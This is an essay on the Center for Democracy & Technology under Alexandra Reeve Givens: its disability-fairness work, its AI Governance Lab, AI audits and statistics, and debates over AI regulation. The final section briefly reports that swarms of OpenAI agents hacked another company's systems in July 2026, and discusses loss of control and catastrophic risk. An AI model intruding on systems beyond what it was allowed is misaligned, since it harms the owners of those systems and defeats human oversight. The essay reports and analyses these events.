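# The Center for Democracy & Technology under Alexandra Reeve Givens and its turn toward AI

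## CDT before 2020 and the ideas Givens brought to it

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that advocates for civil liberties and civil rights in technology policy. It has a second office, CDT Europe, in Brussels. Alexandra Reeve Givens, a lawyer, became its president and CEO in May 2020 and still held the post in November 2026, when Hendrix interviewed her for *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (2026). Over those years, AI went from a theme in several CDT programs to a named priority with its own unit, the AI Governance Lab.

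### Origins and earlier work

Jerry Berman founded CDT in December 1994 with colleagues from the policy staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a four-year-old digital-rights group. The split came out of a fight over wiretapping. The FBI wanted phone companies to build their networks so that police could easily tap digital calls, and in October 1994 Congress passed the Digital Telephony bill, now better known as CALEA, to require this. EFF first opposed the bill, then helped rewrite it, and finally supported it (Garfinkel, 1994, *Cyberspace confrontation*, Boston Globe). In the rewrite, EFF won an exemption for the internet and the removal of language that would have let police start a tap remotely without the phone company knowing.

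Other civil liberties groups condemned the bill anyway. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told Garfinkel that EFF's objections, like the phone companies', had disappeared once the government agreed to pay for the changes. EFF's board then decided to stop making deals in Washington. Meeks (1994) reported in *Changes in the Wind At EFF* that the board had fired Berman over management and finances, which Berman called "baloney". He took the policy staff and several of the corporate sponsors with him. Meeks listed AT&T, Bell Atlantic, Nynex, Apple and Microsoft as sources of CDT's seed money. So from its first month, CDT bargained inside the legislative process, funded partly by companies with a stake in the result.

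For the next two decades, CDT worked mostly on speech, privacy and surveillance. It organized a coalition against the Communications Decency Act, a law against indecent material online whose main provisions the Supreme Court struck down in 1997. It called for a Do Not Track list in 2007, began campaigning in 2010 to update the law on government access to electronic communications, and opposed the copyright bills SOPA and PIPA. In 2013 it sent the US government a letter on behalf of technology companies and advocacy groups, demanding more openness about national security surveillance.

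By 2015, CDT's work also covered algorithms. Its *Digital Decisions Project Description* (2015) proposed bringing companies, researchers, officials and civil rights advocates together to write principles for the fair use of machine learning. It warned that predictions might never be as accurate for minority groups, about whom less data exists, as for the majority.

The longer guide that followed, CDT's *Digital Decisions* (2018), explained step by step how a hiring program can discriminate without anyone intending it. Suppose a company defines a good hire as one who stays for years, and its records show that people who live near the office stay longer. A model trained on those records will favor nearby applicants and reject people from rural areas. Deleting race or sex from the data does not prevent this kind of discrimination, because other facts can act as proxies for them. CDT's example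 was a tool for predicting reoffending that asks whether an arrested person's parent has been in prison, a question whose answer correlates with race in the United States. The guide ended with an interactive tool containing questions for programmers to answer while they design a system.

This was algorithmic fairness work, though it didn't go by that name. It studied whether automated decisions treat groups unequally and how to measure and correct that. It was under way five years before Givens arrived and more than seven before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But when the 2018 guide explained how algorithms come to disadvantage some groups, its examples were women, people of color, rural residents and lower-income neighborhoods, and did not include disabled people.

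### The change of leadership

On September 10, 2019, CDT announced that Nuala O'Connor, its president since 2014, would leave at the end of the month. Walmart (2019) announced the same day that it had hired her as chief counsel for "digital citizenship", a new post covering the company's use of data and technology. Two CDT vice presidents, Chris Calabrese and Lisa Hayes, were to serve as interim co-CEOs while the board looked for a successor, according to Polit's *Leadership Changes at Center for Democracy & Technology*. The search took until spring. Bernstein, the board's chair, and Davidson, the head of its search committee, then wrote to supporters that the board had chosen Givens. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gave her starting date as May 11, 2020.

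Givens began her career as a litigator at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. She was later chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust on the Senate Judiciary Committee under its senior Democrat, Patrick Leahy, where she worked on patents, mergers, net neutrality and online speech. She then became the founding executive director of Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law & Policy. Her experience suited her to dealing with Congress and large companies, but little of it involved AI. In their letter, Bernstein and Davidson wrote about the internet, democracy and individual rights but did not mention AI, which suggests that the board was not hiring with a turn toward AI in mind.

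### Civil liberties together with civil rights

Givens brought a view about the scope of CDT's mission that rests on the distinction between civil liberties and civil rights, which everyday speech blurs. Civil liberties are freedoms that protect a person from interference, such as free speech and freedom from unwarranted surveillance, while civil rights secure equal treatment. Garfinkel, for example, described the 1994 wiretap quarrel as one over "civil rights in cyberspace", though it was about liberties. UW-Stout's short teaching sheet *Civil Liberties vs Civil Rights* (2021) ties the liberties to limits on government and the rights to protection from unequal treatment because of race, gender, disability and the like, in settings such as jobs, schools and housing.

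If a program that scores job applicants on videos they choose to record marks people down for not looking at the camera, it will screen out some blind and autistic applicants who could do the job. A group that watched only for threats to liberty would have nothing to object to, because the program involves no spying or government officials and leaves applicants free to say anything. The wiretap law did threaten liberty, since it made everyone's calls easier to tap, but it singled out no group.

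In a 2020 interview with the IAPP, Givens said that CDT had a long history of fighting for civil liberties and that it was now time to work on them "together with civil rights". Her reason was that "people aren't equally situated to benefit because of systemic inequality". For example, an open internet is worth less to someone whose applications are discarded by a program before any person reads them. Givens kept CDT's older commitment to civil liberties, but argued that protecting freedoms alone does the most for people already best placed to use them.

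CDT's descriptions of itself give a rough idea of how much of this was new to the organization. Privacy Conference 2018's biography *Nuala O'Connor* describes CDT as advocating for "human rights and civil liberties". In June 2023, in comments to a federal agency on AI accountability, CDT (2023) described itself as "fighting to advance civil rights and civil liberties", naming civil rights first. Boilerplate is weak evidence, and the 2015 project on algorithms already had a section headed "Civil Rights". The most likely reading is that a concern of one project became part of how the whole organization defines itself.

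The two goals can also conflict. Givens named the tension between free speech and hate speech among the subjects she wanted to take up. A less familiar conflict involves disability. Finding out whether a program treats disabled people worse requires knowing who is disabled, which is the sort of information a privacy organization would rather companies did not collect.

### The Georgetown project moves to CDT

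Georgetown's institute launched a project on algorithmic fairness and disability in June 2019. *Georgetown Tech Law Institute Announces New Project on Algorithmic Fairness* (Blake and Reid, 2019), a message that disability advocates passed around at the time, conceded that the institute was new to the subject but pointed to Givens's long personal involvement in disability policy. Her father, the actor Christopher Reeve, was paralyzed in a riding accident in 1995, and she was vice chair of the paralysis foundation that carries his name. She told the IAPP that the experience had sharpened her interest in "artificial limits on people's opportunities".

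In October the institute hired Lydia X. Z. Brown, a disability rights lawyer and organizer, to co-lead the work. The announcement, Georgetown Institute for Tech Law & Policy's *Justice Catalyst Fellow Lydia X. Z. Brown Joins Institute Project* (2019), listed three tasks for the project: to find where automated decisions put disabled people at risk, to look for gaps in the law that should protect them, and to bring disabled people into research on fairness.

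When CDT offered Givens its top post, she had to decide whether to leave the project at Georgetown, where it was going well, or take it with her. On CDT's Tech Talk podcast around New Year 2021, she said the debate about biased algorithms had dealt with race and gender but largely left out disability. She thought a small specialist project could change the mainstream debate more easily from CDT, which had 25 years' standing, access to Congress and working relations with companies. She moved the project, and Brown came with it. The Ford Foundation had backed the work at Georgetown, and after the move it also supported the project's first report on hiring. CDT set up an advisory council of disability advocates, lawyers, technical experts and people with enforcement experience at the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that polices job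 discrimination.

One of the project's first reports at CDT was about care benefits. On the podcast, Brown described the cases of Bradley Ledgerwood and Tammy Dobbs, two people in Arkansas who need help dressing, eating and changing position in bed. A nurse used to judge how many hours of care each should get per week. The state then introduced an algorithm that calculated the hours from answers on an assessment, and both lost nearly half of theirs. In Idaho, where the ACLU challenged a similar tool in court, the judge found that up to 66% of the data behind it was too faulty to use. Lawyers in such cases argued that states had denied people due process, changed policy without the public comment the law requires, or breached disabled people's right to live in the community instead of an institution. Givens thought the cases mattered well beyond Medicaid because courts were starting to decide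 what it means for an algorithm to be explainable and how often a state must check one.

In these cases, everyone in the programs was already on record as needing care, and each person could compare their hours before and after the change. The other early report, CDT's *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020), covered hiring, where applicants have neither advantage.

### Why disability bias is hard to measure

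Givens had written about the hiring problem for a general audience in *Slate* in February 2020. In a radio interview about the article, she said that video-interview software compares an applicant's expressions, tone and language with a model built from a company's successful employees (Brisbin and Carrizal, 2020, *How AI Technology Discriminates Against Job Candidates With Disabilities*). Someone whose face, voice or eye contact differs from that model scores badly for reasons that may have nothing to do with the job. Givens said that retraining the software on a wider range of people is hard because the data does not exist and people often do not want to disclose a disability to supply it.

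When disabled applicants don't disclose their disabilities, the usual test for bias, which compares pass rates across groups, also fails. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 are disabled. The software passes 360 of the 900 others (40%) but only 20 of the disabled applicants (20%), a gap that any auditor with full information would spot. But only 30 of the 100 have disclosed. Most of those use wheelchairs, the software reads their faces and voices without trouble, and 12 of them pass. Of the 70 who haven't disclosed, who include people with atypical speech, 8 pass. The auditor will therefore record a pass rate of 40% for disabled applicants and 38% for everyone else (368 of 970), and will conclude that the software is fair.

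Better disclosure would not fix everything. In *Centering Disability Perspectives in Algorithmic Fairness, Accountability, & Transparency*, a panel proposal for a computer science conference in January 2020, Givens and Morris pointed out that disability covers many conditions, most of them uncommon. A dataset may contain so few examples of each that a model treats them as outliers. Gathering more data is also risky because a person's disability can sometimes be inferred from a dataset even with the names removed. Trewin and colleagues had independently reached much the same view in 2019, writing that privacy issues can make such data difficult for developers to collect and dangerous for the people it describes. Givens and Morris also noted that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits what an employer may ask about a disability, and that it was unclear how those limits apply to software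 that infers the answer.

Even a perfect comparison of groups might be less conclusive for disability than for race or sex. The ADA protects the individual, so a tool with even pass rates can still break the law if it screens out one qualified person because of a disability. The EEOC built guidance on hiring software around that point, as Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities* explained. Givens has nonetheless continued to ask for audits. After joining CDT, she co-wrote *In Our Tech Reckoning, People with Disabilities Are Demanding a Reckoning*, which called for audits to cover disability just as they cover gender and race. That demand seems right, but by her own account of the data, auditors can meet it only in part.

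Researchers have partly made up for the missing statistics by asking disabled people directly. For *Screened Out*, a later CDT report, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) had disabled participants complete digital hiring assessments and describe the experience. In a 2026 study, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 19 disabled people, who reported that AI-run job interviews judged them against non-disabled norms and intruded on their privacy. Such studies can show how a tool goes wrong for a particular person but not how often that happens, which is still largely unknown for hiring software.

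## How AI became a program of its own at CDT

In October 2023 CDT added the AI Governance Lab, a unit dedicated to how companies build and test AI systems, whatever their customers later use them for. Much of CDT's earlier work on algorithms, including the disability project, dealt with particular uses such as hiring and care benefits. Since adding the Lab, CDT has also continued to organize AI work by subject, an approach in which staff who work on schools also handle AI in schools, and staff who work on elections handle chatbots that answer questions about voting.

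### AI in the subject teams

Some schools use software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. In August 2025, CDT wrote that its research had drawn attention to these detectors, which have disproportionately affected marginalized students. An AI specialist can measure how often a detector is wrong, but the harm from a wrong result depends on whether the teacher treats it as proof, whether the student gets a chance to answer, and which civil rights laws bind the school. People who work on schools all year know these things better than an AI specialist does, and they also know what vendors tell schools that are buying. A CDT report mentioned in its *December U.S. Newsletter* (2025) found that vendors of AI products for schools say too little about what their tools can and can't do.

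Other teams work in much the same way. During the 2024 campaign, the elections team studied the risk that chatbots would spread false information about voting and wrote recommendations for chatbot companies. The civic technology team, which covers public services, pressed for stronger federal guidance on how agencies buy and use AI. In November 2024, CDT reported that it had gained a seat on a commission set up under a new Colorado law, the first in the country to require companies to assess high-risk AI tools for discrimination.

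The weakness of this arrangement is that each team usually encounters an AI system only after someone has turned it into a product for a school or an employer. No team in particular covers companies' decisions about how to test general-purpose models before release, although those decisions affect the work of all the teams.

### The AI Governance Lab

CDT announced the Lab on Monday, October 23, 2023. Givens spoke at a Senate forum on AI the next day. The White House was expected to issue an executive order on AI the following week, when Britain was also to host an international summit on AI safety. The Lab works on AI governance, the laws, standards and company practices that govern how people build, test and use AI. CDT's newsletter *AI Regulation Heats Up*, which announced the Lab, gave it three tasks: to engage directly with AI companies and with initiatives that bring different interests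 together, to support public interest advocates, and to guide policymakers on standards and best practices.

The Lab's leaders were Miranda Bogen, the founding director, and Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser, both of whom had worked at Meta. Bogen told the IAPP that people tend to see AI expertise as coming only from the industry that builds AI, and that she wanted advocates to have their own. She also thought the debate had too many principles and too little detail. Almost everyone can agree that AI should be accountable, but whether it is depends on the rules for putting that into practice. In a 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen recalled that one of the first questions people asked her was whether CDT had started the Lab to explain what an audit is, since everybody wanted one.

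Bankston told the IAPP that regulators had to deal with existential worries about AI, but also with the everyday systems already affecting people's lives. The Lab's work on audits three years later reflects the same concern with balancing present and future dangers.

CDT continued to work on AI outside the Lab. The newsletter that announced the Lab also featured CDT's Matt Scherer discussing AI in hiring, and his colleagues Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia discussing the failings of multilingual language models trained mostly in English. When Givens listed CDT's January 2025 releases for supporters, she included a report from the Lab, two papers about AI in state government, and research on technology in schools.

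CDT has done both kinds of work in Europe too. In 2023 it pushed for the EU's AI Act to protect human rights comprehensively. A year later the Lab was taking part in work on the EU's codes of practice for general-purpose AI, which was more technical and concerned the models themselves. In the United States, the Lab joined the government's AI Safety Institute consortium.

### What an audit is for

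The Lab's first major report, on demographic measurement, came out in May 2024. CDT (2024) described it as a 120-page response to governments' growing expectation that companies would look for and address bias in their AI systems. The disability project had already found demographic measurement difficult.

The next big report, *Assessing AI* (2025), addressed the question about audits. Bogen used red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to make it misbehave, as an example of the confusion. A company that wants to discover harms nobody has thought of needs a wide range of testers who are free to choose their own methods. To check whether one safeguard works, it may do better with a few specialists and a fixed procedure. A law that required only "red teaming" would let the company pick whichever was easier and say it had complied.

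Bogen sorted assessments by their breadth and by the assessor's independence from the company. The broadest are open-ended, such as interviews with people whom a system might affect. Narrower ones work through a set list of harms or study a single harm in depth, and the narrowest check one number or one factual claim. Open-ended assessments can reveal unexpected problems, but critics can dismiss them as lacking rigor. A single number is harder to dismiss, and a regulator can attach a penalty to it, but it may measure the wrong thing.

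Independence also involves a trade-off, because outsiders with no contract can publish what they like but may have almost nothing to examine. A company's own staff can see its data and internal systems, but the company controls what they may publish. In her talk, Bogen suggested that protection for whistleblowers could change this trade-off.

Bogen's main example was a 2021 New York City law that requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, using a set measure of bias. She thought this approach was excellent for comparing one employer's results with another's but poor at finding forms of discrimination that the measure doesn't cover. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives auditors of the largest platforms unrestricted access to the data they need and requires them to end with a verdict of "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative." But she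 expected these audits to have trouble prompting the right fixes, because nobody has spelled out what a platform should do about a particular risk.

She concluded that no single kind of assessment can do everything. That is hard to dispute, but it does little to help a lawmaker who can choose only one. Her scheme is more useful for identifying what a proposal leaves out.

The Lab's vocabulary problem remains. Bogen had listed "assurance" among the words that people use interchangeably with "audit." CDT later published a report on AI assurance with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and described assurance as a new field focused on making sure AI works as intended.

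### Could chance explain the gap?

Audits of hiring tools often compare two selection rates. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, which Raghavan and Kim (2026) illustrate with a process that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The first rate is 74% of the second, which is below 80%, so under the rule the process has a disparate impact on Black applicants. Raghavan and Kim object to using the rule to measure fairness in algorithms, partly because it isn't a legal rule. The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people applied, and in a small pool the gap might be due to chance.

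Hypothesis testing checks whether a result could be due to luck. The Lab wrote an explainer on it to go with *Assessing AI*. CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter* described the explainer as covering the advantages and disadvantages of using the method on AI systems. The numbers below are illustrative.

A hiring algorithm screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It selects 40 from A and 30 from B, so the ratio of selection rates is 75% and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The auditor starts with the null hypothesis, which is that group membership makes no difference to who gets selected, and asks how often a gap of at least 10 percentage points would still occur. To estimate this, the auditor can write A on 100 cards and B on another 100, shuffle them, deal out 70 as the "selected" applicants, and compare the rates. Over many rounds, a gap of 10 points or more in either direction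 appears about 18% of the time, which is the p-value. Auditors commonly reject chance as an explanation only when the p-value is below 5%, so they can't reject it here.

With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates of 40% and 30%, the answer changes. Luck evens out in large pools, so shuffling now produces such a gap only a few times in a million rounds, even though the ratio is still 75%. The reverse can happen too. With 10,000 applicants per group and rates of 40% and 38%, the ratio is 95%, well within the four-fifths rule, yet chance would produce a gap that large only about four times in a thousand. An auditor needs both the ratio, which measures how big the gap is, and the p-value, which measures how surprising it would be if only luck were at work.

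The 18% result doesn't show that the algorithm is unbiased. Even if the algorithm favors group A by 40% to 30%, an auditor with only 100 applicants per group will miss the 5% significance threshold roughly seven times in ten. A small employer can therefore pass the test mainly because it has few applicants.

A tiny p-value also doesn't explain the gap. The algorithm may be relying on a proxy, such as distance from the office, or the groups may differ in a qualification that the job requires. Whether the employer has broken the law depends partly on which explanation is right, and counting selections can't determine that. The test also assumes the group labels are correct, so it would not detect a problem in the earlier example, where most of the disabled applicants had not disclosed their disabilities.

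Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and a company that runs many tests can choose which to publish. It helps if evaluators follow Bogen's advice in *Assessing AI* and decide what result would worry them before they run the test, then disclose their methods and assumptions.

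### The people inside companies and the pressure on them

*Principled Practice*, a playbook that the Lab published in 2025, is for staff who are supposed to make their companies' AI responsible. Several former leads of responsible AI teams wrote it, drawing on interviews with people who do the job now. According to CDT's summary in *Ensuring AI Works for People* (2025), the former leads advise companies to give these experts real power, sort the work so that it doesn't overwhelm them, set up decision-making structures, and invest in ways to see what is going on across the business. The playbook is the most practical form of the Lab's first task, engaging with companies. Bankston had told the IAPP that he learned at Meta how best to support the internal advocates who have to change their leaders' minds.

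Good procedures don't determine a company's priorities, so a responsible AI team may know which feature is harmful and still be overruled by the people responsible for revenue.

*Risky Business*, which CDT released in January 2026, is about that pressure. According to CDT (2026), it examines how the market strategies and corporate structures of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI shape decisions on matters such as product features, safety and data collection. Advertising is the clearest case. CDT's *The India AI Impact Summit, New AI Developments, and More* argues that a company that depends on ads has reason to maximize the time people spend with its product and the data it collects about them. Such a company may do worse if its chatbot remembers less or suggests that a user stop for the night, even though the user may be better off.

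Companies that give in to such pressure may use "dark patterns," the subject of an earlier Lab report. These are design choices that steer people without their noticing, for instance by holding their attention or pushing them to share personal information. *Risky Business* argues from incentives, so it gives reasons to expect harm from certain business models more than it measures that harm, but it makes a strong case against leaving the checking to the companies alone.

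### Third-party assessment in 2026

By September 2026, the idea that AI systems should be tested or reviewed by someone other than their developer had become popular, including with AI companies. Audits are one form of this third-party assessment. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would place outside evaluators inside the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic and Microsoft have floated similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

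On September 15 the Lab published two articles on the subject. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says that, compared with purely internal review, outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also lists reasons for doubt: evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, nobody can foresee all the ways people will use or misuse a system, and experts don't agree on which risks matter most.

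CDT's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, reviews the proposed designs. Some would have private organizations certify models against particular requirements. Others would create a single testing body or have a government agency approve AI systems before release. Bogen and her co-authors warn that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. In 2025 Bogen had presented the New York hiring law as an early experiment worth learning from, but in this article she and her colleagues wrote that it appeared too narrow to meaningfully change what employers do.

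The Lab also warns about who gains from the rules. Assessors may come to serve the companies they assess, which is known as capture. The rules may also create "regulatory moats," requirements that established companies can meet and new competitors can't. Industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, which could leave out harms to civil rights and civil liberties. For example, an evaluator who checks whether a model will help someone build a weapon has no reason to notice that a hiring product based on the same model rejects applicants with unusual speech.

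This applies Bankston's 2023 point to actual bills. It seems right, but if reliable tests are as hard to build as the Lab says, an evaluator who must cover discrimination, privacy and catastrophe may assess each of them badly. One answer, based on the Lab's own scheme, is to give different assessors different jobs, but somebody would have to pay for all of them.

Bogen said in September that even with good tests, outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

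### AI on CDT's list of priorities

In April 2026, CDT's website listed eight areas of focus in alphabetical order. By mid-September, the menu above CDT's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* showed six "Priority Topics": artificial intelligence, privacy, government surveillance, free expression, elections and democracy, and civic technology. The list no longer included "Cybersecurity & Standards" or "Open Internet".

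CDT probably put artificial intelligence first deliberately. AI would also come first if the six topics were listed alphabetically, but CDT had stopped using alphabetical order. A second menu on the same page arranges the other five topics differently and still begins with AI.

A menu is weak evidence about budgets or staff time, though, and work may continue after its heading is removed. Annual reports that broke down spending or staff by program would be much better evidence. The new menu also lists disability rights under "More Topics," below the six priorities, although Givens brought that project to CDT herself.

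## What Givens argues about AI

Givens's central claim is that protecting people from AI's harms does not hinder innovation. She argued this most fully in 2023, when Congress was starting to consider AI legislation. Critics of regulation think rules against these harms slow useful AI, while people who fear an AI catastrophe think her emphasis on hiring, benefits and privacy misses the larger danger.

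### Three appearances in 2023

On March 8, 2023, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities. The committee's witness list, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), names three witnesses: Givens, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND. On July 12 she spoke at a meeting that Vice President Kamala Harris held with consumer, labor and civil rights leaders. On October 24 she addressed the Senate's AI Insight Forum on innovation, where senators heard from outside experts before drafting legislation.

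Invitations like these are good evidence that officials wanted to hear from her, but they don't show that she changed what they did. In July, for instance, she urged Harris to make the most of upcoming guidance on how federal agencies use AI. Congress had already called for that guidance in a 2020 law, so even if the final version matched her wishes, that wouldn't prove she had shaped it.

### From hiring software to a case for regulation

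Givens (2023), in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, used hiring software to explain what can go wrong with AI more generally. One résumé screener gave higher scores to candidates who were named Jared and mentioned lacrosse. Amazon abandoned another, still in development, that marked down résumés mentioning women's colleges. A researcher testing a video-interview tool answered part of an English-language interview in German, and the software still rated her a 73% personality match for the job. A psychologist who worked with the vendor explained that the algorithm had "pulled personality traits from her voice."

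A hiring tool sold to many employers can turn away the same people across a whole industry, whereas a prejudiced recruiter does damage at one employer. Givens argued that the tool also hurts employers, because they have paid for a product that doesn't find good workers and could get them sued. Applicants often don't know that software is being used to evaluate them, which makes its mistakes hard to challenge. It is also unclear who should keep checking that the tool works, since one company designs it and many others use it.

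Her example from government was MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used from 2013 to 2015 to detect fraud. It wrongly flagged the applications of 20,000 to 40,000 people. Some of them lost wages or money in their bank accounts, and some went bankrupt. Michigan announced a $20 million settlement in 2022, after seven years of litigation.

A skeptic could reply that these cases don't show a need for AI law. Givens attributed the Michigan errors partly to faulty links between databases, an old problem in government computing, and Amazon found the fault in its own tool without a regulator's help. The first point doesn't weaken her argument much, because she spoke throughout of "AI or automated systems," and someone whose wages the state has seized is no better off because the program was simple. The Amazon case is harder to answer, because it suggests that companies already have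 enough reason to fix bad products.

In October, Givens (2023), in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, told senators to reject the idea that "addressing AI harms is somehow counter to innovation." She asked them to picture a small business owner deciding whether to buy a hiring tool. The owner has no good way to find out whether the tool discriminates, because the vendor knows far more about it and the vendor's claims are hard to check. Some buyers will choose badly and others will not buy at all. If the law sets a baseline that every tool must meet, buyers can be more confident in what they buy.

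A made-up example shows how regulation could increase the use of AI. Suppose half the hiring tools on the market are sound and leave an employer $10,000 a year better off, while the other half are faulty and cost the employer $15,000 a year in missed talent and legal trouble. An employer who can't tell them apart expects to lose $2,500 and buys nothing, so even the makers of sound tools lose the sale. Now suppose a law requires testing, which removes every faulty tool and adds $3,000 to the price of the others. The employer now expects to come out $7,000 ahead and buys one.

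But if the tests catch only half of the faulty tools, a third of those still on sale are faulty. With the cost of testing included, the employer expects to lose about $1,300 by buying one, so it again buys nothing. It would also buy nothing if the tests were perfect but added more than $10,000 to the price.

The claim depends on accurate and fairly cheap tests, which often didn't exist in 2023. Givens came close to conceding this when she told the forum that no area needed innovation more urgently than methods for evaluating AI. Yet in the same statement she said flatly that requiring AI to meet basic standards "will not curb innovation", a stronger claim than the state of testing justified.

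The business case also doesn't cover every harm. If an employer has plenty of good applicants, a tool that rejects the qualified disabled ones may cost it almost nothing. Some harms are even profitable, as CDT itself argued in its 2026 report on AI companies' business models. Rules against those harms have to rest on people's rights, and they may well cost companies money. Givens also argues from rights, but she tends to present the two arguments together, as if they always supported the same rules.

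### What she asked for

The October statement built on five expectations that Givens found in two federal documents, a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. AI systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect privacy, come with notice and an explanation, and offer a human alternative where appropriate.

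To put these into practice, she first wanted Congress to require audits or impact assessments. Companies would have to analyze how their tools work and record what they did about the risks, both during development and repeatedly once the tools are in use. Buyers, regulators and the people being judged should learn enough from the results to act on them. She warned against letting companies certify themselves under vague standards, which might not address the real risks.

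She also asked for a ban on discrimination by AI systems and for baseline privacy and security rules, preferably as part of a comprehensive privacy law. She wanted congressional committees to write laws for particular high-risk uses. Her examples included deepfake fraud and the biosecurity and national security risks of frontier models. Finally, she asked for money and standards to make the government's own use of AI a model for others, and for research into measuring and reducing harm. She argued that the clearest way for the United States to distinguish itself from China was to show how a democracy uses AI while respecting its people's rights.

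In March she had put more weight on existing laws. She told the committee that a vendor who misrepresents what its AI can do may be committing a deceptive trade practice, and that a system with a disparate impact may break civil rights law. At the vice president's roundtable, she suggested a task force and shared technical infrastructure for the enforcement agencies, according to CDT's *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023). She also proposed new rules on how recipients of federal money must show they don't discriminate.

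### Would such rules slow useful AI?

Daniel Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), published after that year's midterms, describes two coalitions that Congress could form. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans might join to curb big technology companies and limit the pace of AI. Or pragmatists in both parties might try to speed up adoption and ensure that AI brings tangible benefits.

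The worry behind this is serious, because delay also harms people. If a good hiring tool would help employers find qualified people whom tired recruiters overlook, each month of compliance review is another month in which those people are overlooked. They will never know that the delay hurt them, and no one will testify about them in the Senate. Givens's examples are all of harm from bad tools, so they can't show whether review prevents more harm than it causes through delay.

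Another objection concerns whether the states or the federal government should write the rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and argued for a federal AI law that would override state laws. Without one, a vendor selling in ten states might face ten different audits, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. Givens asked for federal baselines in 2023, but her October statement didn't say whether states could go beyond them. Whether they can has since become one of the main disputes over AI law.

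Givens also argues from the premise that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it. EPIC (2025) argued that there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had held back AI's "rampant spread." That helps Givens against the charge that rules slow AI. But AI spread this way without most of the rules she wanted, so many people evidently adopt tools even when the law hasn't given them reason to trust AI. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-country survey which found that citizens don't want deregulation or unchecked AI innovation. This is evidence that people want rules, but it doesn't show whether they would use AI more if they got them.

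By 2026, groups on the other side were using language much like hers. TechNet, a network of technology executives, called for a federal framework for evaluating national security risks that would promote innovation "while ensuring safeguards exist." Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hoped for a light-touch law that would address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. If nearly everyone agrees that safeguards and innovation are compatible, repeating the claim no longer does much to resolve the debate. The debate is now about what a company must prove, to whom, and how much the proof may cost.

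The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on outside evaluators, shows how hard it is to satisfy both sides. According to a press release from the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors, the bill applies to developers that invest heavily in AI research and spares smaller innovators red tape. That addresses much of the critics' concern about cost. But Givens's main example was a small vendor whose hiring tool discriminates, and such a vendor probably spends too little on research for the bill to cover it.

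### Present harms and catastrophic risks

In July 2023 Givens warned Harris that attention to generative AI, or to "the long term risks of highly capable models," might distract from the ways AI was already affecting Americans. She asked the administration to keep up its work on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too," and did not deny that the long-term risks were real.

At the March hearing, Matheny had emphasized a different concern. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) raises the concern that commercial companies outside the national security system are developing AI faster than government can adapt, and that most of the expertise needed to assess it is in the private sector.

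AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) summarizes the case for putting catastrophe first as the view that possible human extinction or subjugation "dwarfs the significance of all other problems." In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the danger above 10%, according to Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026).

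A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, 800,000 expected deaths remain. Michigan wrongly flagged at most 40,000 people for fraud, and nearly all of them survived. By this reasoning, Congress wastes any time it spends on hiring software.

The multiplication is correct, but it leaves out whether moving effort from one problem to the other would reduce the danger. An employment lawyer who stops working on hiring tools doesn't make extinction noticeably less likely. This is a good defense of CDT's choice of work, but a weaker one of telling a vice president, who can direct far more people and money, that long-term risks might be a distraction.

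Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, took the distraction argument further and called AI chief executives' apocalyptic talk a misdirection play. This may be right about some executives, but it doesn't explain why a researcher would resign over the danger. Barrett also mentioned that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. Loss of control over AI was by then a present harm, which makes the line Givens drew in 2023 between long-term risks and present harms harder to defend.

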